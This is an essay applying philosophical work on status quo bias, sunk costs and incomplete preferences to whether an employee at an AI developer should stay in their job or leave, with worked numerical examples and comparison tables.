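The essay *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's view is status quo bias turned into a theory. Nebel, who defends the bias in some cases, largely accepts the description but denies that it is an objection. But the bias is justified only if the existing thing is valuable. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with every sign reversed and every driver's memory adjusted. Many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left merely because Britain does so now.

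Nebel also discusses a career case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Erin spent years trying to become a great dancer, failed, and became a successful painter. She now prefers painting, but she learns that she could succeed as a dancer after all. If she went back to dancing, she might lose something valuable, her sense of herself as a painter. Nebel counts this as a reason to stay with painting but thinks it may be very weak. An engineer who has come to see himself as a builder of frontier models has a similar reason to stay in his job, and it may be equally weak.

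Nebel also warns that people may use the conservative principle to rationalise what they already wanted, and thinks that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving valuable things. The principle therefore offers little reassurance to employees who worry that their work does harm, and is more useful to someone choosing between two harmless jobs.

Cohen's principle itself has difficulties. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and that it could still reverse these changes. A conservative would surely want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve the college as it now is, provided it still has some value. An employee whose company has dropped the mission they joined for has the same problem, because loyalty to the original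 mission might require them to oppose what the company has become.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler ties the reason to what people value, which fits jobs better. As Nebel presents his view, valuing something involves attachment, and we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. That would explain why a team one has worked with for years seems irreplaceable while an unfamiliar team does not, and why the comparison feels so different a year after a move. But the reason holds only if the present team is worth valuing, and the employee still has to weigh their attachment against everything else at stake.

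Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, raises the possibility that if good things deserve special protection because they exist, bad things deserve special hostility for the same reason. Suppose an employee's job has a value of −10, and a bad job counts as 2 worse while they hold it. The job then counts as −12, so they should leave it for one worth −11. Once they hold that job, it counts as −13, so they should leave it for one worth −12, and so on to worse and worse jobs. Cohen's defenders could say that the bias applies only to good things, but they would need to explain why.

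### Acting for the sake of the past

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that it can be reasonable to do something because of past efforts. In his central case, which the blog post *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes, people have made sacrifices for something valuable that they can no longer finish, but somebody else can. By finishing it, that person ensures that the earlier efforts were not in vain, which Kelly calls redeeming them.

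Present actions cannot cause a change in the past. But they can change what past events mean, as the Prindle Institute (2022) explains in its account of Kelly's view. Kauppinen borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. Nobody in 1618, however well informed, could have known they were watching the start of the Thirty Years War, because that depended on what happened later.

For an employee, the strongest case might be one in which a colleague spent three years on a way of detecting deception in AI models and then fell too ill to continue. If only the employee can complete the method, Kelly's argument gives them a reason to stay in addition to the good the method will do. An outsider might have the same reason, since the efforts were the colleague's in either case, but may not have access to the work.

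Kauppinen extends the idea to a person's own efforts. He redefines sunk costs so that a past investment is sunk only if nothing the person can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. Money spent on a concert ticket is usually sunk, because going to a concert one no longer wants to hear doesn't make the ticket a better purchase. Years of work may not be sunk in this sense. In Kauppinen's example, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction must choose between two equally good charities. The lawyer has an extra reason to pick the one that helps young people with drug problems, because it would put his worst years to some use.

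This reasoning can also count against a job. In another of Kauppinen's cases, a biologist has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's genetically modified cattle feed. The company then offers her a superb laboratory, but if she accepts, the company will soon reverse what she achieved. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to refuse, apart from any moral one. Someone who campaigned for caution about AI before joining a developer could ask whether their job is undoing that work.

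*One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs* (Callahan, 2013) quotes a discussion of Elizabeth Anderson's example of a couple who have spent a lifetime building up a family restaurant. They decline to sell it to a big chain because selling would give their lives the wrong story. A founding member of a safety team might feel the same about handing the team over. That reason is intelligible, but it concerns the founder's own life and must be small compared with a real chance of catastrophe.

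In *Sunk Costs* (2004), Weatherson finds Kelly's idea interesting but wants a fuller theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. His counterexample is Tony Clark, a baseball player whom the Boston Red Sox kept playing long after he had shown he would not justify his $5 million salary. Playing him did nothing to redeem the decision to hire him. *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* also reports the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that people often adopt new ends to make their earlier efforts seem worthwhile.

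Kelly partly answers this worry when he speaks of finishing a *valuable* project. The engineer who has spent six years on a training method he now considers dangerous cannot redeem those years by completing it. He might redeem them by using what he learned to find the method's faults, or by explaining those faults to a regulator. He could do some of that elsewhere, so even if his past gives him a reason to act, it need not give him a reason to keep this job.

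Other defences of honouring sunk costs appeal to future benefits. Robert Nozick thought that people who follow through on their commitments learn to make fewer foolish ones. Doody (2019) argues that people reasonably want others to be able to tell a flattering story about their conduct over time, partly because they want to look like good teammates. An employee who resigns after four months may seem unreliable to the next employer.

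That damage would be a future loss, so it belongs with the other drawbacks of leaving, and counting it doesn't require giving the past any special weight. Weatherson compares a policy of honouring sunk costs to winning a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. It can work well, but it is a terrible strategy when circumstances change, and at an AI developer they can change a great deal between one model and the next.

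### When neither job is better

Some people compare two jobs carefully and still prefer neither, which need not mean that the jobs are exactly equal to them. A researcher may be unable to rank her safety role at a developer against a post in government. If the two jobs were exactly equal to her, an extra $1,000 a year from the developer would make her prefer the safety role. If the extra money leaves her just as unsure, her preferences are incomplete, meaning there are pairs of options she neither ranks nor regards as equal.

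Staying put can then be rational even though the starting point decides the outcome. According to IESE, a business school, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue in a paper that people with incomplete preferences have good reasons to stick to their choices, because this keeps their conduct consistent and gives them some stability.

The researcher could otherwise end up in her old job on lower pay without making any move that goes against her preferences. She could leave for government, which she does not consider worse than her present role, and later return to the developer at $1,000 a year less, which she does not consider worse than government. Nebel mentions a rule, drawn from work by Michael Mandler, that prevents this. Under it, people leave the status quo only for something they like at least as much, and being unable to rank the two is not enough.

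Two people with identical values could follow this rule and rightly stay in different jobs. The entry question would cast doubt on both decisions, since neither person could say they would choose their current job if they were starting over. But an employee should not conclude too quickly that two jobs cannot be compared, because they may know too little about one of them.

### More than two options

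An employee usually has options besides leaving and carrying on as before, such as changing teams, working part-time, speaking out about a danger, or setting a date to leave next year. A choice between two options can pass the test even when a third is better than both.

A capabilities researcher might have a role worth 6 units a year when the best outside job is worth 5. She would join today, and she would stay if she had only just started. But a place on the company's safety-testing team would be worth 9, and she has never asked about it. She loses 3 units a year even though she compared her present role with the outside job correctly. Status quo bias may have affected her earlier, when she decided which options to consider.

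Bostrom and Ord's suggestion of testing options in pairs would solve her problem if she listed all her options. The list grows quickly because options combine. An employee who can change teams or not, work part-time or not, and speak out or not has eight ways of staying, including the present one. Leaving now or in six months, quietly or in public, adds four more. Twelve options make 66 pairs, but eleven comparisons are usually enough. The employee compares the present arrangement with one alternative, keeps the better one, compares that with the next, and so on through the list.

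An option can be better than the status quo without being the best one available. Nebel discusses a search committee for which every applicant would be better than leaving the post empty. Knowing this doesn't help the committee choose among them. An unhappy employee is often in the same position, and may take the first outside offer when a transfer would have been even better.

Stopping early does more harm when moving loses a lot of value. Bader raises a problem for Cohen's bias that also arises from the ordinary losses of switching jobs. Suppose a person's current job has a total future value of 10, a job on another team at the company would be worth 14, a job at a public institute would be worth 16, and each move loses 5.

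| Plan | Value after moving costs |
|---|---|
| Stay in the present job | 10 |
| Move to the other team | 9 |
| Move straight to the institute | 11 |

The employee should go to the institute. If they transfer to the other team by mistake, they will have a job worth 14, and moving on to the institute would bring only 11. They are then inside the range of inaction and should stay, with a total of 9. Every later check will correctly favour staying, although this is the worst of the three results. Anyone who sees a transfer as a first step towards leaving should therefore compare the whole route with leaving directly.

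Pairwise comparisons can also go round in a circle. In the next example, an employee ranks three options on three things they care about.

| | Influence | Family life | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in present role | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Change teams | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Leave | Worst | Middle | Best |

If the employee prefers whichever option is better on more of the three considerations, staying beats changing teams, changing teams beats leaving, and leaving beats staying. Whatever they choose, another option looks better. This usually happens because they have counted advantages without weighing them. If influence matters more to them than the other two considerations combined, staying is best and their preferences no longer form a circle.

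The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that some circles might survive careful weighing, because what makes one option better can depend on what we compare it with. Nebel tentatively suggests that people could then measure every option against the status quo. Their reason to move would then depend on where they started. In the example, an employee who did this would leave, because only leaving beats staying. Someone with the same values who had already left would take the job on the other team, because only that beats being outside.
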